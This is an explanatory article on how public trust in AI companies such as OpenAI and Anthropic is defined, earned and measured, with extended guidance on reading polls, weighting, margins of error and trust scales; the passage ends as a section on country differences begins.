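# Public trust in the companies that build advanced AI: how it is measured, earned and lost

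## What it means to trust an AI company

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), and others include Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. People use the models to look things up, write software, do office work and talk through private problems. The heads of several of these companies say that the technology could do grave harm, and they ask the public and governments to rely on them to develop it with care. Trust is the willingness to rely on them in this way. A company is trustworthy if it would justify that reliance, but people may still distrust a careful company or trust a careless one.

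### Trust, reliance and distrust

Much research on trust, including recent work on AI, starts from the definition in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). The paper defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person trusting it, whether or not that person can monitor or control it. Trust is therefore needed only when a person has something to lose.

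Several things that look like trust fall outside this definition. People cooperate with parties they distrust when somebody will punish cheating, or when they have nowhere else to go. Predictability is not enough either. If a manager always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they bring none. Heavy use of a product is therefore weak evidence of trust. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, point out that people also use a technology because it is convenient, their employer insists, switching is hard or they have no real alternative.

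Philosophers also distinguish trust from mere reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, following the philosopher Annette Baier, explains that a person who relies on an alarm clock can be disappointed when it breaks, but has not been betrayed. Similarly, a subscriber might be disappointed when a chatbot goes down for an afternoon, but would have reason to feel betrayed if they learned that the developer had known of a danger and hidden it.

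Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes trust from mere reliance. For Baier, trust involves counting on the other's good will. Russell Hardin thought self-interest was enough, provided that the trusted party wants the relationship to last and so treats the other's interests as part of its own. Katherine Hawley argues that motive does not matter, and that being trustworthy in some respect means having a commitment and keeping it. The disagreement matters for AI companies because outsiders can rarely tell whether a company keeps a safety promise out of conviction or for fear of losing customers. On Hawley's view, they do not need to know. That works well enough when a promise applies, but AI developers will face decisions that no promise covers, and outsiders will then have little to go on besides the company's motives.

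Trustworthiness is a property of the trusted party, while trust is someone else's attitude toward that party. People usually trust a party to do some specific thing. Distrust is more than a lack of trust, since someone who has never thought about Anthropic neither trusts nor distrusts it. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, a study of 230,576 Reddit posts, defined distrust as active suspicion based on concerns about unreliability, deception or harm.

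### Competence, good will and integrity

Mayer and colleagues argued that people judge a party's trustworthiness by its ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability, or competence, is skill within a particular domain, so an AI developer can be excellent at training models but poor at finding their dangers. One test of the second skill is whether its staff can discover, before release, that a new model would help a criminal break into computer networks.

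Benevolence is the extent to which people believe that a company wants to do them good, apart from any profit in it. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would not go public that year because it wanted to prioritise safety and alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend (Revell, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, 2026). People who believe this reason will see the delay as benevolent, while sceptics will want to know whether OpenAI had financial reasons to wait.

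Integrity means holding to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable. People judge it by whether conduct is consistent and actions match words. Many developers publish a safety framework, which sets out what they will test and what safeguards they will apply as their models grow more capable. A developer that follows its framework even when a rule delays a profitable release gives evidence of integrity. But the principles must also be acceptable, so a person who believes that nobody should build advanced AI will give a company no credit for faithfully pursuing a mission to build it.

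The grounds for trust can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine it. Mayer and colleagues also expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when people know a party mainly by report, and good will to matter more as dealings accumulate. Most of the public knows AI developers only by report, so if the model carries over, evidence of broken promises should be particularly damaging to them. But the model describes two specific parties in an organisation, such as an employee and a manager, and may not apply to millions of people and a company. It did not carry over neatly to chatbots. Lai and colleagues drafted questions on competence, benevolence, integrity and two further qualities, and surveyed 934 people in China. The ten questions they kept grouped instead into how useful the system is, how well it relates to the user, and how far its answers can be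 checked.

### Why more trust is the wrong aim

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What we don't understand about trust*, a talk from June 2013, argues for trusting the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy. Companies and commentators often speak as if more trust would be good in itself, but O'Neill calls that "a stupid aim". Bernard Madoff's clients trusted him, and he defrauded them. Placing trust well means judging each party in a particular respect. O'Neill might trust a certain schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. The sensible reply to "Do you trust them?" is therefore "To do what?", followed by asking whether the party is competent, honest and reliable in that matter.

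A company's popularity is poor evidence of its merit. In the lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill compares judging merit by popularity to an advertiser's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong. The untrustworthy also have to hide what they are, so high trust may reflect successful concealment. O'Neill objects to talk of "rebuilding trust" because trust is given by other people. A company can only be trustworthy and offer evidence that others can use. One good way to offer evidence is to make oneself vulnerable, as a shop does when it takes back socks without asking questions. An AI developer might do this by letting outsiders test a model and publish whatever they find.

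O'Neill dismisses opinion polls as "very bad guides" to actual trust, which probably goes too far for this subject. Even ill-founded attitudes help decide which developer wins customers and how hard voters press for regulation. But polls cannot show which developer deserves those customers. Suspicion is not a safe default either. O'Neill gives the example of parents who mistrusted the MMR vaccine and so exposed children to measles.

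The harder problem is giving people evidence they can assess. O'Neill observed that the systems meant to hold institutions to account often produce documents that non-experts cannot use. These systems can also get in the way of the work. A midwife told O'Neill that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. A long technical report on a new AI model has the same weakness as those documents if hardly any of the people it is meant to reassure can assess it.

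### Answers, data and control of the technology

Headlines about "trust in AI" combine attitudes that have little to do with one another. One is trust in a chatbot's answers. Users form this by trying the product, and they can often check the answers. Pessianzadeh and colleagues classified Reddit posts and found that technical performance and usability were the dominant themes, and that personal experience was the most common reason for trust or distrust. They coded opinions about the companies responsible for the AI as a separate reason.

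Trusting a company with personal or business data is different from trusting its model's output. A lawyer may find a model's drafts excellent and still refuse to paste in a client's file because of worries about what the company will do with the file and how well it will protect it. Lai and colleagues designed their questionnaire to measure trust in the chatbot, and privacy and institutional accountability came up in their interviews as wider concerns outside the questionnaire's scope. They also cite interviews in which users of AI health apps separated confidence in the output from trust in the company.

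People may also trust a company to decide how a powerful technology develops, including how fast to go, what safeguards to require, when to release a model and when to stop. Stewardship means looking after a technology in this way on behalf of people who do not control it. It affects people who have never used the company's products, and nobody can check it through their own experience with a chatbot. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board fired Altman, Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI* (2023) complained that a tiny group of technology leaders, companies and investors controls the course of AI while regulation lags behind. That complaint concerns public trust in AI developers' stewardship, which a poll about the accuracy of chatbots does not measure.

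### Why AI developers ask for unusual trust

Few industries warn the public about their own products as AI developers do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the development of increasingly powerful models, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk later backed his position, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Their companies are still building such models. The warnings may be a sign of honesty, but they also make it more important whether the people giving them can be believed. A common defence of continuing is that less careful developers would otherwise take the lead, but accepting it requires trusting that the speaker is one of the careful ones.

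Outsiders also see little of AI developers' work. They learn how a model behaved in testing largely from the developer's own documents, and a company may run its strongest models internally before anyone else can examine them. O'Neill's point about opaque institutions and arcane expertise fully applies here.

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to address the problem through their legal form. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are now both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Each also has a body with a duty to the mission and power over the board. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories are part of conventional listed companies.

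OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. That nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation. Since a restructuring in October 2025, it has appointed all the directors of the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation can also veto the release of a new model, a power that came from agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

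Anthropic went public in November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes the directors who hold a majority of board seats. The trustees are meant to be independent and to have no financial stake in Anthropic. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

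Both arrangements limit what investors can demand, and both leave room for doubt. At the restructuring, all but one of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business, so the directors were largely overseeing themselves. OpenAI said that a second director would leave the business's board within a year. The Foundation also has a large financial stake in the company, worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

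Anthropic's trustees do not have that conflict, but their power is indirect. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI noted in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), and act mainly by choosing directors. That power has an effect only if they use it. The pseudonymous writer loops found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-seat board was empty shortly before the share sale, so its appointees made up half of the sitting directors and the chief executive had the casting vote. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust. But loops found no such provision in the company's charter and presumed that one existed in the trust agreement, which outsiders could not then read.

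The track record of such guardians is short and discouraging. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School about for-profit companies that gave guardians of a mission the power to override investors. Only three have ever done so: the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where the arrangement failed; OpenAI, where it broke down once; and Anthropic. Three cases are too few to settle whether the idea works, but they make it unwise to treat the legal form as proof of good stewardship before anyone has seen the guardians refuse something investors badly want.

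### Whose trust matters

People depend on AI developers in different ways. Users risk getting bad advice and having their secrets exposed, but they can usually switch to a rival. Business customers risk more because they may build their own products on a developer's model, but they can write some protection into a contract. Employees risk their careers and reputations. They also see more of the company's conduct than outsiders do, so their decisions to stay or leave are informative. Investors risk money, and those who buy ordinary shares in Anthropic know that they will not control the board.

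Governments depend on developers for information about what the models can do, and increasingly for the models themselves. Governments can also inspect, regulate and punish developers. When they do, they replace some trust with control, and a developer's good behaviour under inspection is weaker evidence of how it would behave if it were not inspected.

The general public has the least choice. Mayer and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, tied trust to recognising and accepting a risk, but most people never accepted the risks of advanced AI in that sense. They are exposed whether or not they trust the developers, and those who distrust them cannot avoid the technology's effects by cancelling a subscription. Researchers have no purchases or resignations from which to infer these people's views, so they mostly have to ask.

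## How to measure public trust with surveys

Several pollsters asked Americans about trust in AI companies between late 2025 and autumn 2026, and their results look contradictory. In the largest survey, reported by Anthropic (2026), the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 people, and 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a Morning Consult poll for the technology-policy think tank, found that 14% named AI companies as the institution they trusted most with AI decisions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 24% trusted the leaders of AI companies, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

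*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives two Morning Consult figures for net trust, the percentage of respondents who trust minus the percentage who distrust. Net trust was −14 points for "AI companies" but averaged +8.5 points across ten AI brands.

| Survey | Object of trust | Act | How people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Nov–Dec 2025 | AI companies | Making decisions about AI | "Don't know" stays in the total | 15% trust |
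| ITIF, Feb 2026 | AI companies, among other institutions | Making decisions about AI | One "most trusted" choice | 14% chose them |
| Laughlin, Apr 2026 | Ten AI brands, averaged | Doing the right thing | Four levels, or no opinion | Net +8.5 |
| Laughlin, May 2026 | AI companies | Using AI responsibly | Can or cannot trust them | Net −14 |
| Gallup, May 2026 | Businesses | Using AI responsibly | Levels from "a lot" to none | 27% "a lot" or "some" |
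| Quinnipiac University Poll, Sept 2026 | Leaders of AI companies | None named | Four levels | 24% "a lot" or "some" |

Most of the spread comes from choices that the pollsters made before anyone answered.

### Whom the question is about

Bentley-Gallup (2025) printed Gallup's question in full: "In general, how much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" A respondent might think of OpenAI, a bank that screens loan applications with AI, or an employer that uses it to sort CVs. In Laughlin's survey of 1,048 American adults, net trust to use AI responsibly was −1 for healthcare providers, −7 for banks, −14 for AI companies and −18 for large technology companies. Gallup's 27% is therefore probably a little higher than it would have been if the question had asked only about AI developers.

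A company and its product can get different trust scores. In Morning Consult's US tracking, ChatGPT has a net trust of +18, while its maker, OpenAI, has about +9. Some of the gap may come from people who use ChatGPT but know little about OpenAI, since 44% had no opinion of the company.

Asking about leaders brings in people's feelings about particular executives. In a poll published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, 44% had no opinion of Sam Altman, but only 18% had no opinion of Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Many people who tell Quinnipiac that they distrust "the leaders of AI companies" may therefore be thinking of Zuckerberg or Elon Musk. The verb could matter too. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) asked people to judge the leaders' character, while most of the other questions were about the respondent's own trust. A person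 could answer the two differently, though it is unclear how many do.

### What they are trusted to do

How much people trust AI depends on the task, which fits O'Neill's reply to "Do you trust them?", "To do what?" In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 citizens how much they trusted AI with four tasks. Of these, 47% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in AI to provide accurate information, 38% to create original ideas, 32% to make unbiased decisions and 23% to make ethical ones. The same people answered on the same scale each time, so the 24-point range comes from the tasks.

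The act a question asks about can change which institution people trust more. In Anthropic's survey, 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, while 20% trusted the federal government. Laughlin's survey asked about using AI responsibly, and AI companies scored higher than the federal government, at −14 against −28. Someone could think the government uses AI badly and still want it, rather than the companies, to make the rules. The two surveys also differed in date and answer format, so the act may not explain the whole reversal.

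Questions closer to stewardship tend to produce the lowest trust figures. *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,257 likely voters for the advocacy group Demand Progress, found that 12% trusted the companies developing AI to prioritise safety adequately and 70% distrusted them. That 12% is close to Anthropic's 15%. Gallup's 27% provides background, but these two results more directly indicate whether the public would leave safety decisions to AI developers.

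### The answer scale

Pollsters often offer four levels of trust and then combine them into pairs. Quinnipiac's 24% consists of 3% who had "a lot" of trust in the leaders and 21% who had "some". Demand Progress offered only trust, distrust and "not sure", so people with lukewarm trust had no obvious answer to choose. That may explain why it found half as much trust as Quinnipiac but almost as much distrust (70% against Quinnipiac's 74%).

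Researchers also choose where to draw the line between trust and distrust. Laughlin reported that nearly two-thirds of Americans distrust AI, combining the 36% who do not trust it at all with the 27% who trust it "a little". If the second group were counted as trusting, the same survey would show that most Americans trust AI. Different pollsters get fairly similar results when they ask about similar things on similar scales. In Laughlin's data, 37% trust AI "a lot" or "some", and an Economist/YouGov poll from February 2026 found that 35% have at least a fair amount of trust (YouGov, 2026).

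Checklists and rankings need more care. Laughlin gave people a list of statements about AI companies. Only 12% agreed that the leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, but only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies. At least 60% endorsed neither statement, so the 12% figure alone does not show that most people distrust the leaders.

ITIF's 14% is the share of people who trust AI companies most, not the share who trust them. The published memo does not print the question, but it describes AI companies as one of several "most trusted" choices. The leading choice, an independent scientific or ethics review board, got 22%, and 25% were not sure whom to trust. A person who trusted AI companies a good deal but trusted the review board slightly more would not have counted toward the 14%, so the figure should not appear on the same chart as Gallup's 27%.

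### What to do with "don't know"

Much of the largest apparent contradiction, between −14 and +8.5, comes from people who have no opinion. Morning Consult asks people whether they trust each brand to do the right thing and lets them answer "Don't know / No opinion". In March and April 2026, 73% gave that answer about Anthropic.

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Net trust | Net trust among people with an opinion |
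|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +8 | +31 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 | +16 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | +8 | +12 |

The first four columns of figures come from Laughlin's percentages, and the last divides net trust by the share with an opinion. The three brands look equally trusted on the usual measure. But Anthropic's score comes from a small and fairly favourable group, while Meta AI's comes from a large group that is nearly evenly split. In general,

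$$\text{net trust} = \text{share with an opinion} \times \text{net trust among them}$$

so low awareness pulls any brand's score toward zero. It would be a mistake to assume that the other 73% would feel as warmly about Anthropic if they knew more about it. People who already know a less famous AI company are probably unusual in other ways, such as working with software.

Excluding people who don't know a brand can also make it look worse. About 11% of all adults distrust xAI. Among adults who know of xAI, Laughlin puts distrust at 37%, the fifth-highest of the 3,198 brands that Morning Consult tracks. Both numbers are correct, and anyone quoting one should say which group it describes.

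The surveys roughly agree on how many Americans trust AI companies, but differ on how many distrust them. Averaged over the brands, 25% of Americans trust them "a lot" or "some", while Quinnipiac found 24% for leaders and Gallup 27% for businesses. In the brand data, 17% distrust and 58% have no opinion. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% distrust and only about 2% gave no answer. Nearly everyone has a feeling about the industry as a whole, which they can express when asked about "AI companies" or their leaders, but people who have never thought about Perplexity or DeepSeek can say they have no opinion when asked about those brands.

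The brand average gives Character.AI the same weight as OpenAI, and it includes Microsoft Copilot and Apple Intelligence, which probably gain some trust from the well-known companies that own them. Laughlin also gives the overall figure as 8.5 in one chart and 11.7 in another, without explaining the difference. Small changes in the average are therefore weak evidence that trust has changed.

### Who answers, and how much they count

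In a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random from a list or frame that covers nearly the whole population. The Quinnipiac University Poll dials telephone numbers at random. Gallup surveys a standing panel that it recruits through random phone calls and postal addresses, and people cannot volunteer for it (Bentley University, 2024). YouGov instead uses an opt-in panel, whose members signed up to take surveys, and selects and weights them to resemble the country.

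Weighting means counting some answers more than others. If young men make up 10% of adults but only 5% of the sample, each young man's answer counts double. This corrects the known imbalance and makes the result less precise, because a few people now carry much of the total. The design effect measures how much precision is lost. A common approximation is

$$D \approx 1 + \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of the weights}}{\text{average weight}}\right)^2$$

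YouGov published the numbers for its spring 2026 poll. The weights ran from 0.051 to 5.017, so one person's answer could count almost a hundred times as much as another's. They had an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.809, which gives a design effect of about 1.65. The 1,099 respondents were therefore worth about 664 from a simple random sample. The margin of error for a percentage *p* from *n* respondents, at the usual 95% level, is

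$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{D\,p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With *p* at 50%, this comes to 3.8 points, which matches the margin YouGov reported. Without the weights, it would have been 3.0. Not every pollster adjusts for weighting. Morning Consult gave ITIF a margin of 2 points for 1,976 respondents, and the formula gives 2.2 even without the adjustment.

Online panels can also be biased in ways that the margin of error does not cover, because weighting corrects only for the characteristics that the pollster weights on. YouGov weighted its spring poll on age, race, education and past votes, among other things, but not on use of AI. People who take surveys online may well use AI more than others of the same age and education. Anthropic found that the heaviest users trusted AI companies more than other people did, so online surveys may overstate trust, though it is hard to know by how much. They could also understate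 it, because panel members may have more reason than most people to worry about automated tasks and data collection.

A larger sample does not correct for a panel that differs from the public. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 people, which reduced its sampling margin of error to 0.6 points. But if the panel's members differ from the public by 3 points, the result will be about 3 points wrong whether the survey has 1,000 respondents or 50,000. The extra respondents are useful for comparing states, though Anthropic had only 232 in Alaska.

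Some panel members also pay little attention. In a pilot for the Chinese study of trust in chatbots, Lai and colleagues discarded 73 of 200 responses because people had failed questions designed to catch careless answering. Response rates are also often low. The Program for Public Consultation (2026), at the University of Maryland, drew 2,509 people from several commercial panels with a response rate of 7.6%. A low rate does not prove that the result is wrong, but it makes the result rely heavily on weighting to correct for differences between the sample and the public.

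Telephone polls avoid some of these problems but have others. People may not want to tell a live interviewer that they have no opinion, which could partly explain why so few of Quinnipiac's respondents declined to give one.

### Whether a change is real

Gallup's headline figure fell from 31% in May 2025 to 27% in May 2026. To see whether sampling luck could explain the fall, one needs the margin of error of the difference. It is larger than the margin of either poll because both have errors:

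$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{D_1\,p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{D_2\,p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

The 2025 survey had 3,007 respondents, and according to Gallup (2026) the 2026 survey had 3,270. Gallup gave a margin of 2.8 points for 2025 with the design effect included. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 1.8, and the square of the ratio between the two margins gives a design effect of about 2.5. Assuming the same value for 2026, the calculation is

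$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2.5\times0.31\times0.69}{3{,}007}+\frac{2.5\times0.27\times0.73}{3{,}270}}\approx 0.036$$

or 3.6 points. The fall of 4 points is just outside the margin, so trust probably did decline, by anything from about half a point to 7.6 points. Without the design effect the margin would have been 2.2, and the fall would have looked far more secure than it is.

Rounding weakens the result further. The published 31% could be anywhere from 30.5% to 31.5%, and the 27% has the same uncertainty, so the fall in the sample was between 3 and 5 points. A fall of 3.2 points would be within the margin of error. Gallup's description, "down slightly", seems about right. The evidence for the earlier rise, from 23% in 2024 to 31% in 2025, is much stronger, because the margin on that 8-point change, calculated the same way, is about 3 points. Gallup also reported a steeper fall among young adults,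 but the margin for a subgroup is wider because it has fewer respondents.

The formula assumes that the two polls sampled separate groups of people. If many of the same people answer both times, the comparison becomes more precise, because differences between individuals partly cancel out. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included 1,241 people in both of its 2026 survey waves. Opposition to new local data centres rose by 11.8 points between the two full samples, with a 95% interval from 6.9 to 16.6. Among the people surveyed both times, it rose by 12.5 points, with a narrower interval from 9.0 to 16.1. Gallup draws on a standing panel, so some overlap between years is possible, and the 3.6-point margin may be slightly too wide.

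A more serious mistake is to apply the formula to polls that asked different questions. Only polls that repeat the same question, with the same scale and a similar sample, can show a trend. Anthropic's 15% in late 2025 and Quinnipiac's 24% in September 2026 differ by much more than any sampling margin, but that does not mean trust rose by 9 points.

### Telling people facts before asking

When most people know little about a company or an event, pollsters are tempted to supply the facts. A question that does so, called an informed question, measures how people react to those facts, not what they already thought. For example, one question in the Tech Oversight Project's poll began "As you may know", described a White House dinner that President Trump held for Zuckerberg, Altman and other technology leaders, and then asked for an opinion of such events. Some 42% said these events give technology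 companies undue influence. Many of those people may never have heard of the dinner before the poll, so the result doesn't show how much it had already damaged the companies' reputations.

Accurate facts in a survey question can still push people toward one answer. Demand Progress asked about a bill to stop states from regulating AI. On a plain question, 57% of Democrats said that states should be allowed to make their own AI laws. It then told Democrats that Donald Trump and some Republicans were the main people proposing the bill, and 71% said that their party's leaders should oppose it. The two questions differ in other ways, so naming Trump may not have caused all of the increase, but the second result measures feelings about Trump as well as AI.

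Informed questions have legitimate uses. For example, a campaign may want to know how voters will react once its opponents have explained the facts. A better design gives the facts to only a random half of the respondents, so that the difference between the halves shows the effect of the information. With either design, any report of the percentage should include the facts that respondents were given.

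Question order matters for the same reason. Demand Progress asked its trust question first, before any material about Trump, so later questions could not have influenced the 70% of respondents who said they distrusted AI companies on safety. Answers to a trust question at the end of a poll about AI scandals would deserve much less weight.

### Who paid, and what they released

Quinnipiac University Poll states that the university pays for its polls. Many of the other polls had sponsors with an interest in the results. A sponsor can shape how a poll comes across without falsifying anything, by choosing the topics, the alternatives offered and the results that go into the headline. For example, the title of ITIF's memo is about companies setting limits on AI, which 53% supported when the alternative was giving the military full access. The memo reports only near the end that just 14% trusted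 AI companies most.

Anthropic published an unflattering number about its own industry, which counts in its favour. But the survey also found that 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. Anthropic presented the results alongside its own proposals for mandatory safety testing, so it had an interest in all the results, not only the one about trust.

Comparing a sponsored survey result with an independent one is more useful than dismissing the sponsored result. Demand Progress asked people to choose between requiring developers to meet minimum national safety standards and letting them decide for themselves whether their models are safe. The choice looks loaded, and 86% picked the standards. Quinnipiac asked whether people supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, and 86% again said yes. Demand Progress had an interest in the answer,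 but its survey seems to have got the public's view about right.

Readers should also check whether any questions were left unpublished. YouGov disclosed that its spring 2026 document leaves out 55 questions, and the Program for Public Consultation held back 16 for later release. Pollsters have ordinary reasons for this, such as selling several clients space in the same survey. But when a sponsor releases only three of thirty questions, outsiders can't tell whether the answers to the other twenty-seven support the same conclusion.

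### Using more than one question

Every figure so far comes from a single question. People misread questions, hesitate between "some" and "not much", and answer differently on another day. In the Annenberg surveys, people said in the spring and again four months later how they expected AI to affect the country. The correlation between their two answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Some had no doubt changed their minds, but part of the instability is noise. Random noise matters more when researchers want to find out which people are trusting and why than when they want a national average, where errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. To study those differences between people, researchers prefer a scale, a set of questions combined into one score.

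Lai and colleagues' study, published in November 2026, shows how to build a trust questionnaire. They drew on theory and earlier questionnaires to write 14 statements covering competence, benevolence, integrity, social and emotional responsiveness, and transparency. People rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). After the pilot, they analysed 68 short interviews with students and teachers at a high school to check whether the statements matched how people talked about trust, and revised the wording.

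In December 2025 the researchers gave the 14 statements to a larger online sample. Of 1,227 responses, they dropped 293 from people who failed attention checks, had never heard of generative AI, were under 18 or gave inconsistent details. The remaining 934 came in two separate waves. They used the first wave, of 455 people, to look for a pattern and the second, of 479, to test it. Testing on a separate group is important because a pattern found in one set of answers may have arisen by chance.

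The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer alike, and found three groups. They removed the statements about integrity and two of the three about benevolence, which mostly went with competence instead of forming groups of their own. Ten statements remained: three about usefulness and performance, four about care and social skill, and three about explanations and sources. In the second group of people, a model with these three dimensions fitted the answers well, scoring 0.967 on an index where 1 is perfect. A model with a single dimension of trust scored only 0.767.

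They also checked whether the questions within each dimension agreed with one another. The usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, is roughly

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

where *k* is the number of questions and *r* is the average correlation between them. The three questions on usefulness had an alpha of 0.727, which implies an average correlation of about 0.47. On the usual assumptions, only about half of the variation in answers to one such question reflects real differences between people, compared with nearly three-quarters for the three together. Finally, they tested whether the score was related to things it ought to be related to. People with higher scores did use AI more often and for more purposes.

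The scale's transparency questions have a weakness. They ask whether the respondent *would* trust AI more if it explained how it works, explained its outputs or gave sources. Somebody who distrusts chatbots completely could strongly agree with all three and so get a higher trust score. The researchers acknowledge that these questions may work differently from the rest. When they analysed the three dimensions together, people with higher transparency scores tended to use AI less, as one would expect if some of those who wanted explanations were sceptics. The sample is also young and well educated, with an average age of 29 and two-thirds holding a degree, so its average score would be a poor guide to trust in AI across China.

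Because the scale measures trust in the technology, it has no questions about whether a company would report a danger it had discovered or keep a promise that had become expensive. Dropping the integrity questions may make sense for a chatbot, because users find it hard to separate its honesty from its accuracy, but integrity is one of the most important things to measure about AI developers. The interviews suggest that companies' conduct can also affect trust in the technology. One participant distrusted generative AI in general because developers had trained it on artists' work without permission, and none of the scale's ten questions would have recorded that reason.

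## Finding out why people trust or distrust AI companies

Surveys can show that richer Americans trust AI companies more than poorer ones do, but they cannot easily show why. Income correlates with education, the kind of work people do and how much they use AI, and any of these could produce the gap. Asking people for their reasons helps a little, though people are often wrong about what shaped their attitudes. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one thing for a random half of the participants, and researchers have run few of these on trust in AI companies.

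### Income, age and gender

Americans' trust in AI companies varies more by income than by age or party. In the Morning Consult tracking that Laughlin reported, net trust averaged over AI brands was +23.7 among people earning at least $100,000 and +7.8 among those earning under $50,000. On the question about using AI responsibly, "AI companies" scored +11 among the higher earners and −22 among the lower earners.

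One possible reason is that poorer people expect to gain less. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), a public relations firm's survey of about 5,000 people in five countries, found that 65% of the poorest quarter of Americans expected people like them to miss out on the advantages of generative AI, compared with 47% of the richest quarter.

Surveys seem to disagree about how trust varies with age, largely because they use different age bands. Edelman found that 40% of Americans aged 18 to 34 trusted AI, against 23% of those aged 55 or over. Morning Consult found the lowest net trust in AI brands among Gen Z, at +4.1, and the highest among millennials, at +17.7. For ChatGPT alone, it found net trust of +12.9 at ages 18 to 29, +26.3 at 30 to 44, +20.1 at 45 to 64 and +10.3 at 65 and over. In these figures trust peaks between 30 and 44, so Edelman's 18 to 34 band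 mixes some of the least trusting adults with some of the most trusting.

Young adults also seem to have become less trusting recently. Gallup found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, while the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. Whether the fall is larger than the margin of error depends on how many young adults took part. On the same assumptions as for Gallup's national figure, the margin of error on the change would be about 7.6 points if they made up a fifth of each sample, roughly their share of the adult population. If they made up only a tenth, it would be about 10.7 points, slightly more than the 10-point fall. Morning Consult's finding that Gen Z trusts AI brands least makes a fluke less likely.

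Neither pattern holds everywhere. In most of the 28 countries where Morning Consult tracks ChatGPT, people over 65 trust it least, and young adults do not stand out as they do in the United States. Net trust in ChatGPT is 9 points higher among American men than American women, but women trust it more than men do in 16 of the 28 countries. American women's lower trust therefore probably has more to do with the United States than with women's attitudes to AI in general.

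### The partisan gap

The Harris Poll scores the reputations of 100 of the most visible companies in America. According to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems*, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Donald Trump returned to the White House between the two polls and embraced the industry, which may have reassured some Republicans and put off some Democrats. A constant difference between the parties, such as Republicans' greater faith in markets, would not explain why the gap was so small in 2024.

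Morning Consult's tracking suggests that the recent change has been mostly among Democrats, whose net trust in AI brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. When Gallup asked about businesses that use AI, Republicans were still the most trusting group, but their trust fell furthest, from 41% to 35%. So the gap between the parties widened for AI brands and narrowed for these businesses. The findings are compatible, because a Republican can think well of OpenAI and still worry about what an employer or a bank will do with its software.

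The partisan gap also differs between AI developers. Anthropic's reputation differed by only 1 point between the parties, and it ranked 15th of the 100 companies, while OpenAI ranked 68th. These results came after Anthropic publicly refused the Trump administration's demand to lift safeguards against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The small gap suggests that partisans aren't reacting only to AI, since Anthropic should then show the same gap as OpenAI. But far fewer people know Anthropic, and those who do may be less partisan about technology.

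Ideology seems to matter less than allegiance to a party or a president. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found that left-right views made no difference to the kind of AI regulation people preferred. In Morning Consult's data, independents had lower net trust (+5.9) than Democrats (+10.9) or Republicans (+18.8), which does not fit a simple left-right divide.

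### Differences between countries

Differences between countries are much larger than those between American groups.

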